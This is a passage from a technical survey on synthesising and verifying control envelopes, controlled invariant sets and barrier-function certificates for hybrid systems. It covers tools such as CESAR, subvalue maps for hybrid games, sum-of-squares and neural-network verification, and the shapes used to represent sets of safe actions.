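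U can be extended one decision at a time by adding every state from which the environment can push the system into U whichever action the controller takes. But each round adds only states at most T seconds from the previous U, and a fast train may be unable to avoid an accident a minute before it happens. Kabra and colleagues therefore compare two copies of the system, one that always takes the same action, such as braking, and one that may take any action. Suppose that whenever the first copy is at least as safe as the second by some numerical measure, it remains so after another round. Then, provided that no other action makes the motion end earlier, no choice of actions is safer than always braking, so if braking fails from some state, every other choice fails too. Platzer and Quesel had made essentially this argument for the train by hand, and the two-copy construction makes it a proof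 in the logic that can be reused for other systems.

### Does the search fit "exists, for all"?

Counterexample-guided synthesis searches for coefficients that make certain conditions hold in every state. Kabra and colleagues claim that the search for an optimal envelope cannot take this form, because optimality compares one solution with all the others. This is true when the problem is written down directly, but it doesn't rule out other formulations.

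Finding one valid envelope does fit the form "there is a θ such that, for every state and duration, the conditions hold", where θ is the list of unknown coefficients in templates for the invariant and the guards. The safety condition must hold for every state and duration. The availability condition must hold for every state, and with a finite list of actions, "at least one guard is true" is a chain of "or". With a continuous range of actions, the "or" becomes an inner "there is an action", which a template for a fallback controller removes.

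Requiring the best envelope, rather than any valid one, adds another alternation of quantifiers. There must be a valid θ such that, for every rival θ′, either the invariant of θ′ lies inside that of θ or there is a state where θ′ breaks a condition. To reject a candidate, a checker must now find a better rival and prove it valid in every state, which is itself a synthesis problem.

The extra layer disappears if one searches for the envelope and a proof of its optimality together. The unknowns are then I, U, a rule for how long the environment lets each action run, and a countdown that must fall by a fixed amount in every round that starts in U and does not end in an accident. For the train, U is the set e − p ≤ v²/2B, the environment lets every action run for the full T seconds, and the countdown is the time the train would take to reach e under full braking. At 20 m/s and 150 metres from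 e, the countdown is ten seconds, and it falls by at least one second per second whatever the controller does. Each requirement on the unknowns concerns single states, so the search again has the form "exists, for all". It succeeds only if the chosen templates can express both regions exactly. CESAR's optimality test also searches for a U, but with I already fixed.

Searching repeatedly is an alternative that takes less computation. Given an invariant I, one can ask for a valid envelope whose invariant contains at least one state outside I, then join that invariant to I with "or". Each question fits the pattern and each answer enlarges the invariant, but the process may never end. The claim therefore holds for a single direct question about the best envelope, but it does not show that counterexample-guided methods are useless for envelopes.

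### What it costs to remove "for every"

For the train, a short argument removed "for every t". CESAR automates this step with quantifier elimination, which turns a formula about real numbers and polynomials into an equivalent one without "for every" or "there is". Alfred Tarski showed that this is always possible. The running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, and Kabra and colleagues say this limits what CESAR can solve.

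Long formulas also slow later steps, because the result of one elimination goes into the next. In the Curvebot problem, a car that can drive straight or turn either way at a fixed rate must avoid a single point. The unsimplified invariant has about thirty comparisons but means only that the car is not already at that point. CESAR completes the next elimination in 70 milliseconds with the simplified invariant, but gets stuck with the unsimplified one. It solves the whole problem in 26 seconds if it simplifies as it goes, but without simplification it has not finished after 20 minutes. On the other problems, simplification shortens the final solution by between 5% (parachute) and 92% (coolant system).

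Quantifier elimination also requires the motion to have a polynomial solution. The speed of a falling parachutist follows a hyperbolic tangent, so CESAR instead uses Pegasus, a tool that finds differential invariants, which are formulas that stay true throughout a motion and can be checked without solving the equations. The result is sound but may be too strict. The parachutist may open the parachute once, at any time, and must never exceed a speed m. CESAR permits opening only below the parachute's terminal speed, the speed at which air resistance balances gravity. Suppose that this speed is 5 m/s, that the limit is 8 m/s, and that without the parachute the fall would reach 10 m/s. A person falling at 6 m/s could safely open the parachute and would slow down towards 5 m/s, but the synthesised envelope excludes this state. After an approximation like this, the invariant may also fail the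 availability condition, so CESAR checks that condition separately before it returns a solution.

### Eight benchmark problems

Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems, running it five times on each.

| Problem | What the controller must do | Synthesis | Proof check | Proved optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Stop before e | 14 s | 9 s | Yes |
| Sled | Pass a wall on either side | 20 s | 8 s | Yes |
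| Intersection | Cross before the red light or stop elsewhere | 49 s | 44 s | Yes |
| Parachute | Stay below a speed limit | 46 s | 8 s | No |
| Curvebot | Steer around a point | 26 s | 9 s | No |
| Coolant | Absorb enough heat without discharging too much water | 49 s | 20 s | Yes |
| Corridor | Avoid the walls and the dead end | 20 s | 8 s | Yes |
| Power station | Meet a quota without emptying the store | 26 s | 17 s | Yes |

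In a separate proof check, KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, verified all eight finished envelopes. Their safety therefore does not depend on CESAR's search being free of bugs. The last column has weaker support because Kabra and colleagues did the optimality tests by hand.

The two problems without a "yes" involve motions with no polynomial solution. For the parachute, the invariant is too small. For Curvebot, CESAR found the largest invariant, but two guards are too strict. They forbid a turn if the obstacle lies anywhere on the full circle the car would drive, even if the car could not reach it before its next decision.

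Explicit formulas are not always readable. The train's guard fits on one line, and an engineer can check it against a textbook, but the guards for the intersection are so long that Kabra and colleagues need sixteen abbreviations to write them down, although the problem is only whether a car should coast through a yellow light or brake. They chose the benchmarks to cover different kinds of strategy, but all have only a handful of variables, so the times are weak evidence of how long larger systems would take.

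### One formula for each decision point

Every CESAR sketch has a finite list of actions, a decision at least every T seconds, and an environment that controls only the timing. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) drops these restrictions. Its specifications are programs in which either the controller or the environment may choose a branch, pick any real number, or decide how long a motion lasts or how often a loop repeats. The environment may, for example, control another car.

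In such a program the controller makes several kinds of decision, so one invariant and a list of guards are no longer enough. The solution is a subvalue map, which assigns every part of the program a formula describing states from which the controller can still win the game from that part onward. At a decision point, the controller may take any option that leads to a state where the next part's formula holds.

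Take a game in which a point must stay at x > 0. In every round, the controller chooses between raising the speed v by a as many times as it likes, and lowering v by 1 in return for setting a to any value. The environment then lets x move at speed v for as long as it wants and decides whether there will be another round. The map contains these formulas:

- before the motion, x > 0 and v ≥ 0
- before raising the speed, x > 0 and (v ≥ 0 or a > 0)
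- before lowering the speed, x > 0 and v ≥ 1
- at the start of a round, the same formula as before raising the speed.

At x = 5, v = −3 and a = 2, the controller has to raise v. It may leave the loop only after two increases, when v = 1.

A map can leave the controller stuck even if each of its formulas is correct. Suppose someone replaces the formula for raising the speed with "false". The new formula is still correct, because "false" holds in no state and so can't be wrong about any. But at x = 1 and v = 0, the map now forbids raising the speed, and lowering it requires v ≥ 1, so the controller has no move even though it could have won. Kabra and colleagues therefore require the formulas to fit together, with one condition for each kind of decision point.

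| Part of the program | Condition on its formula |
|---|---|
| Controller chooses between two branches | It implies the formula of at least one branch |
| Environment chooses between two branches | It implies the formulas of both branches |
| One part follows another | It implies the formula of the earlier part, which must end where the formula of the later part holds |
| Environment decides how often to repeat a part | It implies both the goal and the formula of the repeated part, which must end where the loop's formula holds again |
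| Controller decides how often to repeat a part | It implies that the controller can leave after finitely many rounds using only permitted moves, and each round must end where the loop's formula holds again |
| Single step, such as setting a value or letting the system move | It implies that the controller can be sure the step ends where the next formula holds |

The condition for loops needs the words "using only permitted moves". Suppose that in each round the controller may add 1 to x or subtract 1, and that it wants to leave the loop with x ≥ 0. From x = −1, it can win by adding 1 once. But if a map permits only subtraction, a controller that obeys the map moves further from the goal in every round, so the condition rejects the map.

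Even a map that meets every condition allows a controller to go round such a loop forever, as in the example of the robot at the door, because the map only ensures that an exit stays within reach. Bernet and colleagues proved that only safety games have a largest winning strategy. Kabra and colleagues prove that every hybrid game, including those with a goal to reach, has a most permissive map. The two results are compatible because the most permissive map also allows endless delay. Accordingly, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) state in the abstract of the October 2026 conference version of *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* that a player who follows the envelope never loses, and that every finite controller that follows it is a solution.

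The most permissive map assigns to each part the exact set of states from which the controller can win the rest. As with I*, game formulas define these sets, and no algorithm can evaluate all such formulas. The practical method computes explicit formulas backwards from the goal. For simple steps it solves the equations and eliminates quantifiers, as CESAR does. When it reaches a loop, it guesses an invariant, works through the loop's body using it, and then checks the guess.

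Guesses often come from a simpler game. In the example, the method replaces the repeated increases with a single step in which the controller picks a number n ≥ 0 and adds a·n to v. The method checks every guess, so a bad simplification can waste time but cannot produce an unsafe envelope. The check also lets it use CESAR's fallbacks as guesses without first requiring that the actions be permanent. To test for optimality, the method can compute a second map for the environment with the opposite goal. If the two maps' formulas together cover all states at every part, neither map can be larger.

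### Symbolic formulas against polytopes

Kabra and colleagues first applied the method to five problems that CESAR cannot express.

| Problem | What is new | Time | Where the controller can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train that chooses when to decide | The controller picks the moment of each decision | 23 s | Wherever braking can still save it |
| Square track | The vehicle must keep turning for ever | 233 s | Everywhere on the track |
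| Surgical robot | The controller may scale the surgeon's force by any number from 0 up | 168 s | Everywhere inside the boundary |
| Highway | The car in front brakes and accelerates at will | 91 s | Behind the other car and no faster than it |
| Robot with a target | It must reach a corner of a square and stay inside | 21 s | In the strip that includes the target and runs along one side |

The specification in the first problem is easy to get wrong. A train that chooses its own decision times could satisfy it by deciding infinitely often within a second, so that time never advances past that second. The program therefore requires each round to last at least a fixed time.

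The highway result is also stricter than a driver would expect. It excludes a car following at 21 m/s a kilometre behind one travelling at 20 m/s, although on a real road the follower could slow down. The model allows cars to reverse, so the car in front can brake through standstill and keep accelerating backwards at almost the maximum rate. The follower has the same limit, so it may never lose its extra speed relative to the car in front. The result is correct for this model, but a more useful envelope would require adding the fact that braking cars stop.

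On CESAR's eight problems, the new method finds the same envelopes in 12 to 311 seconds, compared with 15 to 312 seconds for CESAR. CESAR had needed at most 49 seconds in its original experiments. Kabra and colleagues observe that the choice and timing of simplifications greatly affect speed, so a two- or threefold difference between such tools is weak evidence that one method is inherently faster.

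They also compared the method with NYCS, a tool that synthesises envelopes for hybrid games and represents sets of states as polytopes. NYCS needs a number for every parameter, so it cannot handle a train whose A, B and T are unknown. Kabra and colleagues point out that one symbolic answer replaces infinitely many NYCS runs, one for each combination of values. This matters most when the values become known only while the system is running.

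For a fairer comparison, they generated 25 quadcopter problems in which every parameter has a fixed value. The quadcopter flies forward at constant speed and can climb or descend, but it must stick with each choice for at least a second. It must reach a safe zone without hitting the floor or any of up to five randomly placed obstacles.

| Tool | Solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| NYCS | 25 |
| Subvalue maps | 17 |
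| CESAR | 0 |

CESAR could not express these problems, which include a goal to reach. The subvalue method timed out after 20 minutes on the other eight, all of which had at least two obstacles. The harder problems were those where obstacles interact. The number of obstacles was not decisive, since the method solved one problem with five. In one problem with interacting obstacles, which the method solved in 68 seconds, a triangular region of empty air is unsafe because a quadcopter there can neither climb past the obstacle above nor descend without hitting the floor.

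NYCS is thus clearly the better tool when all the numbers are known and the sets have flat sides. Kabra and colleagues propose using it to generate guesses for loops inside their own method, where the final check would catch any guess that does not fit.

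## Checking that some safe action exists in every state

CESAR can write its availability condition as a series of conditions joined by "or" because it has a finite list of actions. A motor that can deliver any torque within its limits has infinitely many actions, so the proof must show that a suitable torque exists without specifying which one. This differs from proving that a given controller is safe.

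### Two checks on the same set

Let C be a candidate invariant set for a system without disturbances. A *controller check* tests whether C is forward invariant under one given rule, and an *existence check* tests whether C is controlled invariant. The existence check is harder for a solver because a counterexample is a state where no available action keeps the system in C, so the search over states contains a second search over actions. With disturbances, the search over actions contains a third search, over disturbances.

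The existence check succeeds for every controlled invariant set, while the controller check fails whenever the guessed controller is poor.

Suppose the system x⁺ = 1.5x + u has the safe set |x| ≤ 0.5 and only the actions −0.5, 0 and 0.5 are available.

| Action | States from which the next state stays in the set |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 |
| 0 | −1/3 to 1/3 |
| −0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

The three regions cover the whole interval, so the safe set is controlled invariant. However, x = 0 is the only state from which repeating a single action stays safe. The action 0 multiplies the distance from zero by 1.5 at every step. Repeating the action −0.5 takes the state from 0.5 to 0.25, then −0.125, then −0.6875, which is outside the safe set. A search for a fallback that repeats one action would therefore find only the state 0. A linear template u = θx does no better, because only θ = 0 always gives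 one of the three actions. A controller check can succeed here only if someone first guesses a rule that switches actions, such as "−0.5 when x is positive and 0.5 otherwise".

### Finite lists of actions

When the list of actions is finite, the inner "there is" disappears at once. A counterexample in the example is a state with |x| ≤ 0.5 where all three actions fail:

|1.5x| > 0.5 and |1.5x − 0.5| > 0.5 and |1.5x + 0.5| > 0.5.

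The first inequality requires |x| > 1/3. If x lies between 1/3 and 1/2, then 1.5x − 0.5 lies between 0 and 0.25, which contradicts the second inequality. Negative states contradict the third inequality in the same way, so no counterexample exists.

The formula no longer contains a choice of action, but it can be long. Each of the three actions can fail by sending the state out of the set on the left or on the right, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations to rule out. With k actions and a set defined by m inequalities, there are up to mᵏ combinations, although a good solver discards many of them early.

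The same reduction works in continuous time for switched systems, in which the controller can only choose between modes, such as the gears of a vehicle. A control certificate is then a function h such that, in every state with h ≥ 0, at least one mode satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h). No single mode has to satisfy this inequality in every state, and the certificate does not fix where the controller changes mode. A proof for a fixed switching law is more restrictive, since it fails if the law picks a mode that violates the inequality in even one of these states.

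### Corners and norms

Methods for continuous actions usually assume control-affine dynamics, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, so ḣ is affine in u at any given state. If the available actions form a polytope, ḣ reaches its maximum over them at a corner, so some available action satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h) exactly when some corner does.

The train's available accelerations range from full braking to full acceleration. Under full braking, its margin h satisfies ḣ = 0, which is at least −α(h) whenever h ≥ 0. Full braking is therefore a safe action in every state with h ≥ 0, so the existence check needs no search.

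If a system has m actuators, each with its own limits, the set of allowed actions has 2ᵐ corners, but the highest possible ḣ can be found without listing them. If actuator j can act between −ūⱼ and ūⱼ and changes ḣ by vⱼ per unit, it can add at most ūⱼ|vⱼ|. The highest possible ḣ is therefore the uncontrolled part plus the sum of these terms, which is a weighted norm of v. If the limit is instead that the length of the whole action vector is at most r, the action can add at most r times the length of v. A disturbance that adds its own linear term to ḣ lowers the total by a similar norm in the worst case. The action and the disturbance contribute separately, so the result doesn't depend on which is chosen first.

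Dai and Permenter (2022), in *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints*, combine the corner argument with polynomial certificates. To show that some action works in every state with h > 0, they prove the equivalent condition that h ≤ 0 in every state where all corners fail, since those are exactly the states where no action works. This condition no longer requires finding an action for each state, so an optimiser can prove it with sums of squares. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative, and finding such a sum is a convex problem.

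A small case shows how the proof works. Let ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, let h = 1 − x² and let α(h) = h. Write r₊ for ḣ + h under u = 1 and r₋ for ḣ + h under u = −1, so that r₊ = 1 − 2x − 3x² and r₋ = 1 + 2x − 3x². A corner works if its r is at least zero. For every x,

(1 + 7x²)(x² − 1) + (1 − x)² r₊ + (1 + x)² r₋ = (1 − x²)².

If both corners fail at some x, the second and third terms are at most zero. The right-hand side is at least zero, so the first term must also be at least zero, which requires x² ≥ 1. At least one corner therefore works in every state with |x| < 1. At x = 1 and x = −1, the corner that pushes inwards holds the state still. The proof does not use a controller. The multipliers here are 7x², (1 − x)² and (1 + x)². In larger problems, a computer finds the multipliers.

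For a given h, the full form of this method is exact if the multipliers can have a high enough degree, but it needs a multiplier for every combination of corners. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has 16 corners and so 65,536 combinations. To search for h, Dai and Permenter use a simpler sufficient condition with one multiplier per corner and one extra. The unknown h still multiplies the unknown multipliers, so they alternate between solving for h and solving for the multipliers, holding the other fixed, while enlarging an ellipsoid inside the certified region. This search can stall, and its result depends on the first guess.

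### Dropping the controller

Leaving out the controller can help because a certificate may exist even when no polynomial controller of the chosen degree goes with it. Dai and Permenter demonstrate this with control Lyapunov functions, which certify that some action always brings the system closer to a target and satisfy almost the same condition as control barrier functions. For one function of degree 8 on a system with two state variables, the region they could certify directly was larger than any they could certify using polynomial controllers of increasing degree.

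They also studied a pendulum whose motor delivers at most 4.6 N·m. Holding the pendulum horizontal takes about 4.9 N·m, so the motor has to swing it up. A degree-4 certificate covers the state where the pendulum hangs straight down. Each optimisation took about 0.15 seconds.

The computing cost does not always favour the existence check. For a quadrotor model with 13 state variables, each optimisation took the following time.

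| What the optimiser searches for besides the certificate's multipliers | Time |
|---|---|
| A linear controller | 11 s |
| A cubic controller | 1,540 s |
| A controller of degree 5 | Ran out of memory at 128 GB |
| No controller | 615 s |

The existence check is faster than the search for a cubic controller, but takes 56 times as long as the search for a linear one. If a linear controller certifies a large enough region, there is little reason to use a slower method. Otherwise, raising the controller's degree soon becomes impossible, while the size of the existence check does not depend on any controller. *Fossil 2.0* fixes a controller because Edwards and colleagues expected solvers to perform badly when it was left open. For a control-affine system with a polytope of actions, the corner argument removes much of that difficulty.

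### Where the corners mislead

In discrete time the corner argument can fail in every state of the safe set. Take x⁺ = 1.5x + u again, with the safe set |x| ≤ 0.5, but let u be any number from −2 to 2. At x = 0 the two corners lead to −2 and 2, both outside the set, while u = 0 keeps the state at 0. Neither corner is admissible anywhere in the set, since the admissible actions at x run from −0.5 − 1.5x to 0.5 − 1.5x. Checking only the corners would therefore wrongly reject a set that is controlled invariant.

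The argument fails because staying in the set requires a single action that keeps the next state both at most 0.5 and at least −0.5. One corner satisfies the upper bound and the other satisfies the lower bound, which doesn't guarantee that one action satisfies both. The same problem arises in continuous time when a system must satisfy two barrier conditions at once, such as a lower and an upper limit on speed.

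Eliminating u works where trying corners does not. The example places four limits on u:

u ≤ 0.5 − 1.5x, u ≥ −0.5 − 1.5x, u ≤ 2, u ≥ −2.

An admissible action exists exactly when no lower limit exceeds an upper limit. The limits −2 and 2 never conflict, and neither do −0.5 − 1.5x and 0.5 − 1.5x. The lower limit −0.5 − 1.5x exceeds the upper limit 2 only if x < −5/3, and the lower limit −2 exceeds the upper limit 0.5 − 1.5x only if x > 5/3. Neither happens within the safe set, so every state in it has an admissible action.

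Farkas' lemma extends this reasoning to any number of action variables. Linear inequalities have no common solution exactly when multiplying them by some non-negative numbers and adding the results gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1. A counterexample to the existence check is then a state together with such multipliers, and a solver can search for both at once. This removes the inner "for every action" but adds one unknown for each inequality.

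### Unions of barrier functions

*Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (Jiang and Clark, 2026) uses Farkas' lemma to check several simple functions h₁ to h_N instead of one complicated one. Each function's region is the set of states where it is at least zero, and the protected set is the union of these regions. At any moment the controller obeys the condition of one function whose region contains the state, and it may switch to another. Earlier methods required the controller to obey several conditions at once where regions meet, which could leave it with no allowed action or make it stop short of its goal.

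The controller can switch between functions under two rules, each with its own check. Under the first rule, it switches when the current condition leaves it too little room to act. The check is that in every state in the union of the functions' regions, at least one function's condition is workable. Under the second rule, it switches when the current function's value gets low and another function's value is high enough. The check is that every function's condition is workable throughout its own region.

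The two checks give different results for a raft that drifts right at 1 m/s with no control. The regions are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, described by 1 − x², and x ≥ 0.5, described by x − 0.5, with α(h) = 2h. The raft leaves the left region, so that region is not invariant and the stricter check fails. By then the raft has entered the right region, where it stays. The looser check succeeds because the left region's condition holds up to x = 0.5 and the right region's condition holds from there on.

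The looser check takes more work because it must consider every group of regions that can overlap. N functions give up to 2ᴺ − 1 groups, though an earlier step discards the empty ones. Jiang and Clark tested both checks on a point that moves in the plane at up to 1 unit per second in each direction and must avoid a diamond-shaped obstacle. Four linear functions, one for each side, cover almost all the safe states.

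| Certificate | Verification time |
|---|---|
| Four linear functions, looser check | 48.95 s |
| Four linear functions, stricter check | 0.16 s |
| One function of degree 4 | 197.21 s |

The single function also protects a smaller region than the union. This obstacle suits the method because its sides are straight and the point can stop at any time, so linear functions work. The stricter check takes time that grows linearly with the number of functions, while the looser check takes time that grows much faster and depends on how the regions overlap.

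### Barrier functions that are neural networks

A neural network can describe regions that low-degree polynomials cannot, but the proof must then cover the network's gradient as well as its value. The general solver dReal can prove this, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *SEEV* that it typically handles only three or fewer state variables or small networks.

The method applies to networks with ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each one. The gradient is constant inside each piece, so the existence check again involves a linear function of u. By Nagumo's theorem, the check need only cover pieces that meet the boundary b = 0, where b is the network's output.

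The difficult states are those where pieces meet, because the gradient jumps there. Consider b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which four ReLU neurons can compute. The region where b ≥ 0 is a diamond with a corner at (1, 0). In the piece above that corner, where x₂ ≥ 0, the gradient is (−1, −1). A check that used only this gradient would accept the velocity (1, −1), because b would not change at that gradient. But this velocity takes the state into the piece below, where b falls at 2 units per second, so the state leaves the diamond at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore require an action that moves the state into a particular piece and keeps b from falling in that piece.

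The computation needed grows with the number of pieces along the boundary. During training, Zhang and colleagues penalise networks in which nearby boundary states activate very different sets of neurons, which reduces the number of pieces. The verifier then tests each piece against sufficient conditions that are easy to check before it tests the exact conditions. Any state that fails is added to the training data, as in other counterexample-guided methods.

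For networks with smooth neurons, which have no linear pieces, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. On each one, they compute linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output, its gradient and the system's motion. For the action, they take the better of each actuator's two limits. If the resulting lower bound on ḣ + α(h) is at least zero at every corner of a triangle, the condition holds throughout it. If the bounds are inconclusive, they split the triangle at its longest edge and try again. Each row below is a different system.

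| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | No result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | No result |

Vertovec and colleagues added two systems with a control input to the standard benchmarks: a point in the plane and a cart-pole with four state variables. These appear to be the two rows without a dReal result. The method proved every network valid over the whole state space, on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The amount of computation depends on more than the network's size. The first and last rows have networks of the same shape, but the last needed about 2,000 times as many regions.

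The corner argument also works with general-purpose neural network verifiers. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write the existence check for the verifier α,β-CROWN. The verifier checks that in every state of a box, either h is negative or the maximum of ḣ + αh over the corners of the control set is at least zero, where α is a positive number. For control-affine systems, this condition is equivalent to the original check. The verifier can bound tens of thousands of smaller boxes in parallel.

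The rest of the tutorial shows how much easier it is to verify that a condition holds for every disturbance than to verify that a suitable action exists. Li and colleagues handle disturbances by adding them to the verifier's inputs, alongside the state. They have no equally simple step for actions, and all their stability checks, including the one with disturbances, start from a given controller.

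### Invariant sets when the motion itself is a network

If a neural network models the system's motion in discrete time, testing the corners is no longer enough. The linear bounds that Ye and colleagues compute still work, because they divide the available actions into pieces that need only one test each. For example, take x⁺ = 1.5x + u with |u| ≤ 2 again, and the cell of states from 0 to 0.25. The action u moves this cell to the interval from u to 0.375 + u. Whether that interval lies in the safe set can change only when one of its ends crosses −0.5 or 0.5, at u = −0.875, −0.5, 0.125 and 0.5. These four values divide the range of actions into five pieces, and it is enough to test one action in each.

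| Piece of the action range | Action tested | Next states | Inside the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −0.875 | −1.4375 | −1.4375 to −1.0625 | No |
| −0.875 to −0.5 | −0.6875 | −0.6875 to −0.3125 | No |
| −0.5 to 0.125 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 to 0.1875 | Yes |
| 0.125 to 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 to 0.6875 | No |
| 0.5 to 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 to 1.625 | No |

The test also shows that every action from −0.5 to 0.125 is admissible throughout the cell, so the existence check gives part of the set-valued policy without extra computation. With two action variables, the dividing points become lines and the pieces become polygons.

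Ye and colleagues tested the method on two neural network models, using a desktop computer with a recent graphics card. The first network, with two hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons, modelled a car keeping its lane. At the finest resolution, which divides each of the two state variables into up to 1,024 parts, computing the invariant set took 3.8 seconds with steering limits of 5° and 0.9 seconds with limits of 10°. The second network, with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, modelled a turbulent flow that pushes a vehicle around in the plane. Computing its invariant set took 80 seconds with up to 1,024 parts per variable, 245 seconds with 2,048 and 2,056 seconds with 4,096.

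These proofs apply to the network that models the car, so they don't guarantee that the real car has a safe action in every state. The lane-keeping network has a mean squared error of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ on test data, but this average doesn't bound the error in the worst state, and a state near the edge of the set may have no margin for error. Ye and colleagues leave the extension to uncertain models for later work. Hashimoto and colleagues allowed for modelling error in their grid, which made their set smaller.

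### From an existence proof to a working controller

Unlike a successful controller check, an existence check gives the user a condition instead of a controller, so the user still needs a way to find an action that satisfies it each time the controller runs. Dai and Permenter do this by solving a small optimisation problem that finds the smallest available action satisfying the condition. For control-affine systems this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

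The resulting controller can be discontinuous where few actions are safe. Jiang and Clark note that it is continuous if, in every state, some action satisfies the safety condition with a margin and lies strictly within the actuator limits. The largest invariant set usually fails this requirement at its edge. For example, if ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the only safe action at x = 1 is u = −1, which is at the actuator limit. Their checks therefore require a small margin in every state, which excludes a thin strip of the set.

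Switching also needs a margin, because a controller that changes mode infinitely often in a finite time is useless. Jiang and Clark let the controller leave a function when its margin falls to a low threshold, and enter another only where its margin is above a higher threshold. If the thresholds differ by 0.6, the margin changes by at most 2 per metre and the system moves at no more than 3 m/s, then at least 0.1 seconds pass between switches.

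Computers also hold each action constant between updates, which a continuous-time proof does not cover. Suppose a controller for the earlier system ẋ = x + u updates every 0.1 seconds and the state is at x = 0.9. With α(h) = 100h, the condition permits u = 1, which moves the state to about 1.10, outside the set, before the next update. With α(h) = h, the highest permitted action is about −0.79, which moves the state only to 0.91. The existence check succeeds with either choice of α, so it does not detect this difference.

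## Shapes used to describe a set of safe actions

Solving an optimisation problem at each step gives a controller one safe action, but a learning agent that makes its own choice needs the whole set A(x). The exact set may have a curved outline or several separate parts, so most methods store a simpler shape instead. A useful shape makes it easy to test whether a proposed action belongs to it, find the permitted action nearest to a proposed one, draw a permitted action at random, and prove that every action in the shape is admissible throughout a region of states. The last task matters because sensors have errors, so the controller often has only an approximate estimate of its state.

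### An obstacle dead ahead

Suppose a vehicle drives at constant speed and chooses a heading between −90 and 90 degrees, where 0 is straight ahead. An obstacle straight ahead leaves only headings from −90 to −20 and from 20 to 90 degrees admissible.

The smallest interval that covers both ranges runs from −90 to 90 and includes the collision course. A controller may choose any action in the shape, so a single inadmissible action voids the safety guarantee. The shape must therefore lie inside A(x). This inner approximation may leave out some admissible actions, which makes the policy less permissive but still safe, as long as at least one action remains.

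The largest interval inside the admissible headings covers only one side, or 70 of the 140 admissible degrees. Every convex shape has the same problem because it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The headings −30 and 30 are both admissible, but a convex shape that contains both must also contain 0, which is not admissible.

A list of two intervals keeps all 140 degrees but does not determine which side to take. If the vehicle takes the nearest admissible heading, a proposal of 1 degree becomes 20 and a proposal of −1 becomes −20. If the proposals alternate between slightly above and slightly below 0, the vehicle zigzags towards the obstacle. It stays safe because every heading it takes is admissible, but it may soon have to turn much harder. At exactly 0, two headings are equally near. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action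 Projection*, assume a convex shape, which guarantees a unique nearest action. They call this assumption mild because designers usually build convex inner approximations anyway. For this vehicle, a convex shape would exclude half the admissible headings. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a drone with the same two-interval problem and notes that learning methods had no common way to handle several intervals.

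### Lists, intervals and half-spaces

CESAR's envelopes list a finite number of actions, each with a guard, which is a condition on the state that must hold for the action to be permitted. A program tests an action by evaluating its guard, and finds the nearest permitted action, or a random one, by going through the list. A proof about a guard covers every state in which the guard holds. The list can get long. A drone with four rotors and ten thrust levels for each has 10,000 combinations, and the best thrust may still lie between two levels.

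An interval stores a lower and an upper limit for each action variable. A program finds the nearest permitted action by replacing any value beyond a limit with that limit. It draws a random permitted action by picking each variable independently within its limits.

*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar et al., 2020) computes an interval of steering angles for a car that must stay at least a fixed distance from a round obstacle. Its barrier function requires more distance the more directly the car faces the obstacle. The paper proves that, for a given orientation, every steering angle permitted at the boundary is also permitted farther away, at any speed up to the car's maximum. One interval per orientation therefore covers a whole region of states, and a verifier checks that none of these intervals is empty.

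One of their examples is a car with a 4-metre wheelbase that must stay at least 4 metres from an obstacle. If the obstacle is almost dead ahead, their formula puts the boundary 7.7 metres away. There, the front wheels must turn by between about 42 degrees and their limit of 45 degrees, to the left if the obstacle is slightly to the right and to the right if it is slightly to the left. The barrier function thus allows only one direction, whereas a list of two intervals leaves the choice open, but the permitted angles jump from one extreme to the other when the car's heading crosses the direction of the obstacle.

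For control-affine systems, a barrier condition is a linear inequality in the action, p·u ≥ q, where p and q depend on the state. The actions that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a line or plane. If u violates the inequality, the nearest action that satisfies it is u + p(q − p·u)/|p|². With p = (3, 4) and q = 2, for example, the action (0, 0) becomes (0.24, 0.32). This formula ignores actuator limits, so when there are limits, the controller has to solve a small quadratic program instead. The controller can draw a random safe action by sampling available actions until one satisfies the inequality. For an action to be safe throughout a region of states, it has to satisfy the inequality for every p and q that occur there.

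*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024) uses a half-space to keep a point away from a round obstacle. The action is the point's next displacement, with each component between −1 and 1. The next position must lie on the near side of the tangent to the obstacle at the spot nearest the point. Since this action includes speed as well as direction, one convex shape can contain moves to both the left and the right. The half-space still excludes many safe moves. If the obstacle has radius 1 and its centre is 1.5 ahead, the point may move forward by at most 0.5. This rules out a diagonal move of 0.9 forward and 0.9 sideways, which would never come closer than 1.06 to the centre.

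### Polytopes

The intersection of several half-spaces can form a polytope. Testing an action means checking each half-space's inequality, and finding the nearest permitted action is again a quadratic program. Hit-and-run sampling draws random actions from the polytope. It starts at a point inside, picks a random direction, finds where the line through the point in that direction leaves the polytope on either side, and moves to a random point in between. After enough of these moves, the position hardly depends on the starting point.

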